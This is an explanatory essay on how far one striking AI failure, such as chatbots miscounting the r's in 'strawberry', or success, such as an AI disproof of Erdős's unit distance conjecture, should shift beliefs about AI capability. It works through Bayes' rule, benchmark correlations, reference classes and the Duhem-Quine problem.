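# How much one striking failure or success should change beliefs about AI capability

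## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

People often form their opinion of artificial intelligence (AI) from a single example, such as a chatbot failing at a task that a child can do, or a computer program settling a problem that defeated mathematicians for decades. How much one example should change their opinion is a question about evidence, like the one a doctor faces when reading one test result or a juror faces when hearing one witness. Probability theory gives a standard way to answer it. AI adds its own difficulties, because machines and people fail at different things and because the oddest examples spread most widely.

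### A miscount and a disproof

In mid-2024 social media users began asking chatbots how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry". Many chatbots answered two, but the right answer is three. Language Log's *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* (2024), a post on a linguistics blog, includes an exchange in which a user spelled the word out and counted the r's one by one. ChatGPT replied that this was a clever way of splitting the word but that there were "still just two". The error was common enough that Xu and Ma (2025) studied it in large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots.

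Many people who shared the example drew conclusions about much more than letters. One user posted a picture of the miscount and called it "The screenshot I show everyone who tells me they're using AI for anything". In VentureBeat's *The strawberrry problem*, the machine-learning engineer Chinmay Jog argued that the miscount shows the models are pattern-matching algorithms, incapable of understanding or reasoning. *Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry* (Sarkar, 2025), an essay on why people share foolish AI answers, gives a version used in arguments about jobs: "How can AI take your job? It can't even spell strawberry!"

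The second case is a success. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine points spaced one unit apart in a row give eight such pairs, and a three-by-three grid with the same spacing gives twelve. Erdős showed that, for large n, a grid with carefully chosen spacing gives slightly more pairs than one with unit spacing. The number of pairs then grows like n raised to the power 1 + C/log log n, where C is a constant, and the term C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows. He conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, and most experts agreed.

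On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its unreleased models had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's construction arranges n points so that at least n to the power 1 + δ pairs are exactly one unit apart, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin soon showed that δ can be 0.014. The model was general-purpose, with no special training for mathematics. Nine mathematicians published a shortened proof with their own reflections in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026).

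Here too, people drew conclusions that went well beyond the geometry result. OpenAI wrote that AI was about to take "a very serious role in the creative parts of research", especially AI research. On the day of the announcement, the commentator Alan D. Thompson ticked off the first two of fifty items on his checklist for artificial superintelligence, in *First ASI indicators achieved* (2026). *Erdos Proof and AI Capabilities* (2026) is a policy brief from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against building superhuman AI. It begins with the proof, and in it the institute goes on to warn of human extinction and call for international restrictions.

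Some of these conclusions may well be true, and the mathematical ones have held up better than the others. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that by August 2026 OpenAI had announced ten further results, and many mathematicians were speaking of a phase transition in what AI could do in their subject. But even a true conclusion may not follow from the case offered for it. Going from what one system did once to what AI systems can do in general requires an inference, which most of the people quoted above made in a single sentence.

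### What the words mean

A *vivid case* is one striking AI failure or success that draws attention on its own, apart from any systematic test. The strawberry screenshot and the unit distance proof are both vivid cases. Sarkar points out that hardly anybody who asked a chatbot about strawberries needed to know the answer, and that they wanted a reply to show other people.

It is easy to confuse a system's capability with its reliability when judging a striking failure or success. *Capability* is what a system can do under good conditions, even if it doesn't do it every time. *Reliability* is how often it succeeds when people repeatedly give it the same kind of task. In *blueberry hill*, Healy (2025) described asking GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, how many times the letter b appears in "blueberry". He got a wrong answer, but a student of his who tried the same thing got the right one. The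 student's result is some evidence that GPT-5 could do the task, and the two results together are evidence that it could not do so reliably. Most chatbots of 2024 miscounted letters about half the time, according to *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026).

The unit distance proof is at the other extreme. A single correct proof shows that the model could find one, however many other attempts fail. It doesn't show how often the model finds it. OpenAI investigated that only after checking the proof, by running its models on the problem again with varying amounts of computing time. Predicting whether the same model will solve the next open problem requires knowing how often it succeeds, as well as that it can.

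*Performance* is what a system does on a given occasion, and *competence* is the underlying ability that an observer hopes to infer from it. In April 2026 ChatGPT's official X account boasted that the chatbot could at last count the r's in "strawberry", and it could. TechRadar (2026) reports that when users tried "cranberry", which also has three r's, one got the answer one and TechRadar's own writer got two. The chatbot's correct answer on "strawberry" was therefore a poor guide to its competence at counting letters. Performance can also fall below competence, as when a tired pianist fluffs an easy passage.

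A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks, scored the same way for every system and summarised in an average. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) built one from 414 multiple-choice problems in an international school mathematics test. An early version of ChatGPT got 82% of them right, while people recruited online averaged 67%.

An average like that doesn't show which problems a system got right. Dreyfuss and Raux found no relation between how hard people found a problem and how likely ChatGPT was to solve it. From the same pool, they drew one set of problems that people mostly solved and another that people mostly failed. People scored 78% on the easy set and 23% on the hard one, while ChatGPT scored 66% on both. This is a *jagged profile*, a pattern of strengths and weaknesses that does not follow what humans find easy or hard. The name comes from the AI researcher Andrej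 Karpathy, who wrote of "jagged intelligence" in 2024 after a leading model gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger.

Jaggedness weakens the strawberry argument. An adult who cannot count the letters in a short word will almost certainly not manage algebraic number theory, so for people it is sound to infer the large failure from the small one. The same inference is sound for a chatbot only if its abilities follow the same order of difficulty, and by 2026 they plainly did not. Li (2026), in *Can AI really do maths, or is it just guessing cleverly?*, compared the miscount with the Erdős result and concluded that the strawberry example does not prove AI bad at mathematics.

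### Bayes' rule in odds form

The word "evidence" has a precise meaning in probability theory, and Bayes' rule is the formula that goes with it. Let H be a claim, for instance that a certain model can do original mathematical research, and let E be the case that somebody has just heard about. Write P(H) for the probability of H before hearing about the case and P(H | E) for its probability afterwards. The rule is

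P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

The same formula holds for the claim that H is false. Dividing the first formula by the second removes P(E), which appears in both, and leaves a simpler statement:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so odds of 1 to 1 mean a probability of 50%, and odds of a to b mean a/(a + b). The *likelihood ratio* is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false.

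Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that an AI model can do original research. She then learns that it has solved an open problem, and she judges this news three times as likely if the model has the ability as if it lacks it. This likelihood ratio of 3 multiplies her odds of 1 to 1 by 3, giving 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%. If she had judged the news equally likely either way, the ratio would have been 1 and her probability would have stayed at 50%.

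Her belief would have stayed the same however surprising the news was. Surprising news has a small P(E), meaning the reader did not expect the event, but P(E) cancels in the division. Even a very improbable case is no evidence for a claim if it is equally improbable whether the claim is true or false.

The ratio also depends on both the case and the claim. Suppose a chatbot miscounts the letters in "strawberry". The usual explanation is that chatbots read text in chunks of several letters. If that is right, a chatbot that reasons well will miscount about as often as one that reasons badly, so the ratio for the claim that the chatbot cannot reason through a long problem is close to 1, and the miscount is almost no evidence for that claim. The same miscount can be strong evidence about letter counting. If the only possibilities are that the chatbot miscounts half the time or one time in a hundred,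 the miscount is fifty times as probable under the first, and a reader who began at even odds should end at 50 to 1, or 98%, that the chatbot miscounts half the time.

The updated probability also depends on the starting probability. If the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 3, a sceptic who gave the claim 10% moves to 25%, and an enthusiast who gave it 90% moves to 96%. They still disagree, even though they agree on how strong the evidence is. Both updated correctly, though one of them may have started with an unreasonable probability.

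The mathematician Timothy Gowers, one of the nine who wrote the companion paper, reasoned this way in public without using the formula. He first heard about the unit distance result on a video call and mistakenly thought the model had proved Erdős's conjecture. He spent the evening "adjusting my world view", because he thought that if AI could find such a proof, it might soon be all over for mathematicians. The next morning he learned that the model had found a counterexample, and he was relieved, even though either way an AI had solved a famous problem without help. He explained that he could more easily imagine a counterexample coming from a model that still lacked some essential mathematical ability, since a computer might try many things and eventually get lucky, whereas a proof seemed to need a major new idea.

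Gowers gave no numbers, but invented ones can illustrate his reasoning. Suppose the claim is that the model has all the essential abilities of a research mathematician. If the claim is true, let the model have a 30% chance of producing a proof and a 30% chance of producing a counterexample. If it is false, let the chances be 1% for the proof and 15% for the counterexample. The likelihood ratio is then 30 for the proof and 2 for the counterexample. Someone who initially gave the claim a 20% probability, or odds of 1 to 4, would raise it to 88% after hearing of the proof, but only to 33% after hearing of the counterexample.

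Nearly all the difference comes from the bottom of the ratio, the probability of seeing such a case if the claim is false. This probability is usually the harder of the two to judge, because it depends on how well one can imagine other ways the case could have come about. Gowers could picture the model having got lucky, but he did not say that it had. He would have recommended the paper without hesitation for the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals. He also bet that AI would soon solve many problems that nobody could explain away as easier than they had looked.

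### From a case to a revised belief

The question usually comes up when someone who already has a view of AI sees a screenshot or an announcement of a striking failure or success. Suppose a reader thinks, partly from benchmark scores and partly from her own use of chatbots, that current models are good at school mathematics and unreliable at anything new. After she sees the result, her view may change a lot, a little or not at all. How much should it change?

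To answer, she has to settle which claim the case bears on and what else could have produced it. She also has to find out how she came to hear about the case. OpenAI had tried its model on a whole collection of Erdős problems, and Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine mathematicians, cautioned that the result does not show all the times AI has offered a wrong proof. And she needs to know what the benchmarks behind her earlier view measure, since a model with a given average over 414 school problems could still make a silly mistake one day and produce an original proof the next.

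## What a single case can prove and what it can only suggest

One verified success proves that an AI system can do a task. It is only weak evidence of how reliably the system can do that task or which other tasks it can do. A single failure is also weak evidence on both questions. Most of the conclusions people drew from the strawberry screenshot and the unit distance proof were about other tasks.

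### Whether a system can do something at all

Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* introduces a collection of unsolved problems that the research group uses to track AI in mathematics. It borrows a mathematician's term to describe results like the unit distance disproof as an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to research. Later failures cannot disprove that AI has this capability.

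A single failure proves less than a single success. When a chatbot miscounts the letters in a word, that proves only that it sometimes miscounts. It may still be able to count letters, and may get the same word right a minute later, as GPT-5 did with "blueberry". Repeated failures make an inability more plausible but never prove it.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares how much success and failure should change beliefs when testers try to make a model produce harmful output. Suppose the claim is that some prompt will make the model give a certain harmful answer. If testers get the answer and can reproduce it, the likelihood ratio for the claim is 1/ε, where ε is the probability of a false alarm, so a 1% chance of a false alarm gives a ratio of 100. If they try many prompts and never get it, the ratio stays close to 1, because a model that gives the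 answer very rarely would probably have produced the same result.

The same arithmetic applies to useful abilities, with lucky guesses in place of false alarms. Psychometrics, the science of testing people, allows for guesses with a method that Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, describe for use with AI. The guess probability is the chance of a right answer without the skill, and the slip probability is the chance of a wrong answer despite the skill. If a question has four options, a guess probability of 25% and a slip probability of 10%, a right answer has a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.25, or 3.6, in favour of the skill. A wrong answer has a ratio of 0.75/0.10, or 7.5, against it. If the answer can instead be any whole number from 0 to 999, a blind guess succeeds once in a thousand. With the same slip probability, a right answer then has a ratio of 900, while a wrong one has a ratio of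 only about 10.

By this calculation, failures are stronger evidence than successes in a multiple-choice test, but much weaker evidence when the answer is open-ended. The probability of a slip matters too. A pocket calculator almost never slips, so one wrong product means it is broken. Treating one silly answer as proof that a chatbot lacks a skill assumes that the chatbot slips as rarely as a calculator.

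A correct mathematical proof is even less likely to be a lucky guess, because every step in a long chain has to be right. If somebody with no understanding had an even chance of getting each of a hundred steps right, the whole proof would come out right about once in 10³⁰ attempts. A more realistic worry is that a proof looks right but isn't. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Epoch AI in an interview that he had counted 12 or 13 papers on the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem, posted online within two months. All but one were nonsense, and from the style he thought language models had written them. The most troublesome had a reasonable introduction, and he had to read to the middle to find statements that made no sense.

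A machine-checked proof removes this worry. A person or an AI writes each step in a formal language, and a program called a proof assistant accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules, so persuasive writing doesn't help. A reader still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem as stated in ordinary mathematics, and has to trust the proof assistant, but neither of these involves luck.

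A model can still find the proof by luck. Before the unit distance result, Litt expected the models of the time to settle some mildly interesting conjectures with "pass at 1 million", meaning at least one success in a million attempts. A model with a one-in-a-million chance on each attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a million. A success would prove the existence claim that the model can solve the problem, but a mathematician who asks it once will almost certainly get nothing useful.

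### How often it succeeds

Estimating a success or failure rate requires the *denominator*, the number of attempts the reported case came from. Epoch AI offers its problem collection partly as a denominator for AI results in mathematics, because a list of impressive solutions doesn't show how often AI solves problems of similar interest.

Suppose that the denominator is known. A model has answered 1,000 questions of one kind and got 900 right, and p is its chance of getting the next one right. A reader who knew nothing about the model beforehand might have treated every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. Each right answer multiplies the weight on a given value of p by p, and each wrong answer multiplies it by 1 − p. After k right answers out of n, the weight is proportional to

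pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

This curve is a beta distribution, and the average value of p under it is (k + 1)/(n + 2). For 900 correct answers out of 1,000, the estimate is 901/1,002, or 89.9%. If the model then gets one more question wrong, the estimate falls to 901/1,003, or 89.8%, however foolish the mistake looks.

How far one more answer moves the estimate depends on how many answers came before it:

| Record so far | Estimate | After one more failure | After one more success |
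|---|---|---|---|
| No answers | 50.0% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| 9 right out of 10 | 83.3% | 76.9% | 84.6% |
| 90 right out of 100 | 89.2% | 88.3% | 89.3% |
| 900 right out of 1,000 | 89.9% | 89.8% | 89.9% |

In the rows where the model has a good record, a failure moves the estimate further than a success does. After 900 successes in 1,000 attempts, a failure moves it about nine times as far. The reader already expects the model to succeed about nine times in ten, so a failure is more surprising, and this isn't a bias against the model.

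Somebody with no other information should therefore change their mind a good deal after a single answer, but most people have at least heard whether a system is any good. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) and *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) apply this kind of updating to language models, and both allow a prior that includes earlier knowledge instead of a uniform prior.

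One can measure how much such knowledge should count. Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, asked Claude Opus 5.5, a language model made by Anthropic, to guess how well named AI systems would score on various benchmarks. Claude saw a few sample questions and some public facts about each system, but none of the system's results on that benchmark. On 277 pairings of a system with a benchmark, the guess was about as accurate as an estimate from four of the system's own graded answers. On 400 newer pairings, it was as accurate as an estimate from eight.

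Suppose a reader's general impression of a model gives her as much evidence as four graded answers, and she expects the model to get 80% of some kind of question right. One failure should lower her estimate to (4 × 0.8 + 0)/5, or 64%, and one success should raise it to 84%. Shifts this large are right if she is relying on reputation, but they would be too large if she had seen a thousand graded answers. The figure of four is rough, with a 90% interval from 0 to 10. Shan and colleagues also found that on benchmarks released after Claude's training data ended, Claude ranked systems little better than sorting them by release date would, so a general impression may be less informative when the systems or the tests are new.

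All this assumes that the answers are independent draws from one kind of task, but answers in screenshots seldom are. If twenty people post the same miscount of the letters in "strawberry", their posts are good evidence about that word, but as evidence about counting letters in general they are closer to one failure than to twenty.

A single failure matters far more when the claim is that failures are very rare. Suppose a company says its software misreads the amount on a payment slip less than once in a thousand times. If the true failure rate is p, the probability that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound of about 3/n at the 95% confidence level, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Three hundred trials without a failure rule out failure rates above about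 1%, but not lower rates. Supporting the company's claim takes about 2,995 trials without a failure, according to *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026).

One failure among the trials raises that number, as *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) notes in applying the rule to object detection by laser sensors. With exactly one failure the bound is near 4.7/n, so the company would need about 4,700 trials instead of 3,000. One failure can change a reader's beliefs even more. Suppose she is 99% sure that a system fails once in a million uses, and allows a 1% chance that it fails once in a thousand. She tries it once and it fails. The failure is a thousand times as probable under the higher rate, so her odds for the lower rate drop from 99:1 to about 0.1:1, and her confidence in it from 99% to 9%.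 If a model had instead answered 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, one more wrong answer would lower her estimate of its accuracy by about a tenth of a percentage point.

Even so, a single failure can be evidence that a model is safer than expected. Kaur compares two hypotheses about how often a model gives harmful answers, with one rate twice the other, in a test of 520 prompts. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, one harmful answer favours the higher rate by a factor of about 1.5, while none would favour the lower rate by about 1.3. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the expected number of harmful answers is about five or two and a half. Seeing only one then favours the lower rate by a factor of nearly seven, so anyone who concludes from it that the model is worse than they thought has updated in the wrong direction.

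### How far the ability extends

A single result is evidence about other tasks only to the extent that the abilities they require tend to occur together. Litt recalled that a computer search found the first counterexample to a conjecture of Euler's about sums of powers. The discovery was genuine but gave no reason to expect the program to do anything else in number theory. By contrast, a person who can multiply six-digit numbers can nearly always multiply three-digit ones.

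A simple model shows how far a result on one task should shift expectations about another. In a population of AI systems, each system's ability at two tasks is measured in standard deviations above or below expectation. If the two abilities are jointly normal with correlation ρ, a system that is x above expectation at one task should be, on average, ρx above expectation at the other, with a remaining standard deviation of √(1 − ρ²).

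Suppose a system does 2 standard deviations better than expected at geometry. If geometry and programming ability have a correlation of 0.8, the estimate for programming rises by 1.6 standard deviations, give or take 0.6, and the system is almost certain to beat expectations there too. If the correlation is 0.3, the estimate rises by only 0.6, give or take 0.95, and there is about a one in four chance that the system is worse at programming than expected. A bad result lowers the estimate in the same way. A single answer is also a noisy measure of ability. If its correlation with geometry ability is only 0.5, the programming estimate in the first example rises by 0.8 instead of 1.6.

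Scores on different benchmarks correlate strongly across AI systems. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs of the same type, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs of different types. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.79 among twelve benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional or office work, over 96 versions of recent models. Every pair had a positive correlation. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collected published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found that two numbers per model accounted for over 90% of the variation on the benchmarks that models shared. Scores on five benchmarks were enough to estimate a model's other published scores with a median error of about four points.

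Researchers often summarise such data with factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that would explain why scores rise and fall together. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Other studies have found two or three factors. *ADELE technical blog* attributes the disagreement to changes in the models tested and to sets of benchmarks too narrow to cover the possible tasks.

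Part of the correlation in these numbers comes from comparing old models with new ones, which makes breadth look easier to infer than it is. A model from 2019 will lose to a model from 2025 on nearly any test, whether or not the abilities are related. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found an average correlation of 0.82, which fell to 0.71 after he removed the general improvement over time. Model size has a similar effect. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in open models' scores is largely a proxy for model size. Controlling for size lowered his average correlation from 0.64 to 0.48.

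The lower figures apply to a vivid case. A reader who hears that a new model from a leading company has done something remarkable should already expect more of it because it is new and probably large, so she learns only that it did better than that. With a correlation of 0.71, a result 2 standard deviations above expectation raises the estimate for another task by 1.4 standard deviations. With 0.48, it raises the estimate by about 1. Either is a reason to expect more of the model elsewhere, but much less than a one-for-one transfer. These estimates are uncertain. Zhu found that the share of common variance due to the main factor fell from 74.5% to 59.6% after a correction for release date, but the 95% interval for the drop includes zero.

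The averages also hide pairs of abilities that are barely correlated. Krakauer found a correlation of only 0.04 between a coding test and a test of hard general knowledge. Among four benchmarks, he found an average correlation of 0.90 for eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 0.43 for four models released after September 2024, when companies began to sell models specialised in reasoning. Four models are far too few to establish a trend. However, *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study of more than 4,000 open models, also found that some kinds of training that made models better at following instructions went with worse performance on loosely specified reasoning problems. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) had already reported a negative correlation between the benchmarks used to measure these two abilities.

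Hardy and colleagues also estimated each model's general ability separately from its skill at particular tests and its developer's habits. Of the models in the top 1% of the leaderboard, only one stayed in the top 1% when they ranked by general ability, although about 90% of models stayed in the top tenth. An extreme score was therefore a fair sign that a model was good but a poor sign that it was among the very best. The same may be true of striking successes, since they are also extreme results.

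*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a 2025 Epoch AI post by Greg Burnham, gives two possible explanations for why AI abilities go together. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, many abilities are separate, and scores rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds.

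Burnham found a small hint of the contingent world. After the general component, the next largest pattern in the scores distinguished Anthropic's Claude models, which at the time were unusually good at operating software and weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. That matched what Anthropic was thought to be working on. In the deep world, the unit distance proof should raise expectations of the same model in law or medicine. In the contingent world, it mostly shows what the developer has worked on. OpenAI's statement that its model had no special training for mathematics makes the proof better evidence of breadth than a specialised system's proof would have been.

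All these correlations compare one system with another, so they support inferences such as "this model is better than its rivals at coding, so it is probably better than them at mathematics". They don't show that a model that can prove a hard theorem can also do an easy sum, because that depends on whether the model finds the same things hard as people do. Shan and colleagues tested both kinds of prediction. On four of five large benchmarks, Claude's guesses explained 69 to 91% of the differences between systems, while its ratings of difficulty explained only 7 to 42% of the differences between questions.

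### What kind of task a case belongs to

Before a case can change an estimated success rate, someone has to decide which rate it should count towards. A chatbot's miscount of the r's in "strawberry" is a failure at arithmetic, because it is a counting error, but it is also a failure at spelling and at trick questions meant to catch a chatbot out. Suppose the chatbot had previously answered 950 of 1,000 arithmetic questions, 10 of 20 spelling questions and 2 of 4 trick questions correctly. By the formula above, the same miscount would leave an estimated success rate of 94.8% for arithmetic, 47.8% for spelling or 42.9% for trick questions, depending on the category chosen.

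Every event belongs to many classes, and nothing in the event itself determines which is the right one. Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference class problem. A wide class has plenty of data, but much of it is about tasks unlike the one at hand. Narrowing the class makes the cases more relevant but leaves fewer of them, until only the question that was asked remains.

Some classes of question are still better than others for generalizing from one failure. The choice depends partly on what the reader wants to predict. Somebody who plans to use the chatbot for invoices should care about arithmetic, while somebody who wants help with crosswords should care about letters. A class is also better if belonging to it predicts failure. If chatbots miscount letters because they read text in chunks, they should miscount letters in other words too, as ChatGPT did with "cranberry". That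 supports grouping questions about letters together, but there is no similar reason to group them with questions about invoices.

Benchmark labels only partly match what the questions under them have in common. Hardy and colleagues shuffled questions among benchmarks at random and found that flexible statistical models still fitted the answers well. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) finds that two separate abilities best account for the answers to a planning test: reasoning about which actions are possible and what they lead to, and working out which situations a plan can reach or must pass through. Strength in one did not make up for weakness in the other, so "it can't plan" may be the wrong description of a failure that involved only one of them.

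Another approach is to derive the classes from the data. A good set of classes makes a model's average score predictable but leaves its single answers fairly uncertain. *SkillEval* (2026) extracts shared skills from test problems and estimates how well each model has mastered each one. Its predicted scores on whole benchmarks had a correlation of 0.989 with the real scores. Its predictions for individual questions were much less reliable. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, the method would assign the higher chance of success to the first about 82% of the time.

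### What a score assumes about ability

Jo and Wilson, in a position paper that they first posted in 2025, argue that the trouble starts before anyone chooses a class. People treat a benchmark score as a direct measurement of capability. But a score is only a count of right answers, and to get from the count to a capability one needs a theory of what being capable means. They set out five such theories, all of which come from the testing of people. Each theory implies something different about a single wrong answer:

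| Theory | What ability is | What one wrong answer does |
|---|---|---|
| Classical test theory | The average score a test-taker would get without random error | Lowers the average by one question's share |
| Item response theory | A hidden level, set against the difficulty of each question | Lowers the estimate more if the question was easy |
| Cognitive diagnostic models | A list of skills, each mastered or not | Casts doubt on the skills that the question needs, allowing for slips |
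| Bayesian network skill models | Skills that depend on one another | Casts doubt on related skills as well |
| Response-time models | Accuracy together with speed or effort | Counts differently depending on how much effort went into it |

Nearly all reports of benchmark results rely on classical test theory, usually without mentioning it. The theory treats errors as random, so they cancel out over many questions. Jo and Wilson think this is reasonable for people but false for AI, whose errors shift systematically with the wording of a question, the model's settings and the conversation so far, so they add a term for each of these to the theory. Asking more questions in the same style will not average such errors away. A screenshot shows only one wording in one conversation, so a reader cannot tell from it whether a failure comes from these errors or from a lack of ability.

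To show that the choice of theory matters, Jo and Wilson tested seven small open models on eight tasks, with several wordings of each question. Average scores and item response theory ranked the models in mostly the same order. The two theories that break ability into skills, a diagnostic model and a Bayesian network, gave different results for social reasoning. The models did badly at recommending films, which the diagnostic model could explain only as poor social reasoning. The Bayesian network also included a skill for world knowledge, which could account for some of the same errors, so it gave the models markedly higher marks for social reasoning. The reference class problem therefore also arises inside a formal model. Because Jo and Wilson drew both skill maps themselves and intended them only as a demonstration, the experiment shows that the choice of theory can change a verdict but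 not how often it does.

Jo and Wilson recommend that evaluators publish a card with each result, stating what a higher score means, how the tasks are structured, which sources of variation the test averages over, and whether the conclusions hold under other theories. They also answer two objections. The first is that benchmarks are rough tools for engineers who need quick comparisons and don't care what "capability" means. That seems right for engineers choosing between two versions of a model, and Jo and Wilson accept it, but people soon cite the same scores in claims about scientific progress. The second objection is that a test should predict what happens in real use, whatever it measures. They agree that prediction is the final criterion, and reply that an explicit theory helps to specify what a test is predicting.

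People who argue from one case also need a theory of how abilities are related. Someone who dismisses a chatbot because "it can't even spell strawberry" assumes that counting letters is a prerequisite for harder work. That assumption suits people but not chatbots, which can do some hard tasks while failing at ones people find easy.

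## What else could explain a failure or a success

A system can fail at a task it is able to do, or give a right answer without having the ability that the task is meant to test. A model may fail to solve a logic puzzle because it ran out of room to write the answer, or appear to solve an open problem because it found the solution in an existing paper. The more likely such explanations are, the less a striking case should change beliefs about ability. Physicists face the same difficulty when an experiment contradicts a theory, and philosophers of science have argued about it for more than a century.

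### The Duhem-Quine problem

Suppose a reader believes that a model can solve logic puzzles, and so predicts that it will solve a particular one. Her prediction also assumes that the puzzle has a solution, the prompt states the rules clearly, the model has room to write out its answer, and the grader marks it correctly. Each of these is an *auxiliary assumption*, something other than the claim under test that must also hold for the result to bear on the claim. Let H be the claim and A be all the auxiliary assumptions together. If H and A jointly imply success and the model fails, we can conclude only that at least one of H and A is false, not which one.

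The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, part of a 1906 book, that an experiment in physics can never condemn a single hypothesis, only a whole group of them. For example, Newton's theory that light consists of tiny particles implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly in water, and some physicists thought this had refuted the particle theory. Duhem replied that the prediction also rested on assumptions about how matter attracts and repels the particles, so physicists could have built a particle theory that agreed with Foucault's result if they had thought it worth the trouble. He compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to guess what is wrong from the symptoms of the whole body, while a watchmaker can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel.

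In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), the philosopher W. V. Quine went much further, holding that statements about the world face experience "only as a corporate body", and that this body is the whole of science, including mathematics and logic. Anyone can keep holding any statement true by making drastic enough changes elsewhere, if necessary by pleading hallucination or amending a law of logic. By the same reasoning, no statement is safe from revision.

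Philosophers often treat the two views as one, the Duhem-Quine thesis. Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, shows that Duhem claimed much less than Quine. Duhem applied his argument to physics and thought that physiologists could often test one claim at a time. He also limited the size of the group of assumptions tested together. Gillies points out that when the astronomers Adams and Le Verrier worked out where Uranus ought to be, they relied on many assumptions, but not on the assumption that bees make honey from nectar. Duhem also thought that scientists have a "good sense" that settles what logic leaves open. The physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot gave up the particle theory of light after Foucault's experiment. Logic did not force him to, but Duhem thought that holding out much longer would have been unreasonable.

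Gillies prefers a mixture, in which the problem can arise in any science but only a limited group of hypotheses is ever under test. That version suits AI, because when a chatbot fails at a puzzle, the possible causes include the prompt, the tools, the time limit and the marking, but the failure gives no reason to doubt arithmetic itself.

Good sense is not always a reliable guide to which assumption is at fault, because very similar anomalies can have different causes. In the 1840s Uranus was departing from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. Adams and Le Verrier kept the theory and rejected the assumption that astronomers knew all the planets. They calculated where another planet would have to be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune less than a degree away. Mercury's orbit also departed slightly from the prediction, and Le Verrier proposed another unknown planet, Vulcan, closer to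 the sun, but nobody could find it. Einstein's general theory of relativity explained the discrepancy in 1915 by replacing Newton's theory.

### How Bayes' rule divides the blame

Logic alone doesn't determine whether a failure refutes H or A, but a reader who assigns a probability to each can calculate how much the failure should lower both probabilities. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that a model has some ability (H) and a 60% chance that the test is fair (A), and treats the two as independent. A model with the ability seldom fails a fair test but often fails an unfair one. A model without it usually fails either way.

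| Combination | Probability before | Chance of failure | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able, fair test | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.024 |
| Able, unfair test | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.224 |
| Unable, fair test | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.108 |
| Unable, unfair test | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.076 |

The products add up to 0.432, the probability of a failure. The two rows with an able model account for 0.248 of that, so after a failure her belief in the ability should fall from 0.80 to 0.248/0.432, or 0.57. The two rows with a fair test account for 0.132, so her belief in the test's fairness should fall by more, from 0.60 to 0.31.

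Now suppose she had been 95% sure that the test was fair. After the same failure, her probability that the model has the ability falls to 0.27. Two people can therefore agree about what happened and about the model beforehand, yet draw very different conclusions from a screenshot because one is more confident that the test was fair.

The philosopher Jon Dorling developed this approach with an example from astronomy, which he first analysed in 1979 and returned to in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (1982). The moon appears to be speeding up very slowly, and Laplace calculated that Newton's theory accounted for this. Adams later found a mistake in the calculation, so the observations now contradicted either the theory or an auxiliary assumption that effects such as tidal friction were too weak to matter. Astronomers blamed the auxiliary assumption and hardly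 doubted Newton. Dorling put their initial belief at 0.90 in Newton's theory and 0.60 in the auxiliary assumption. By his formula, the contradiction lowers the first only to about 0.897 and the second to about 0.003.

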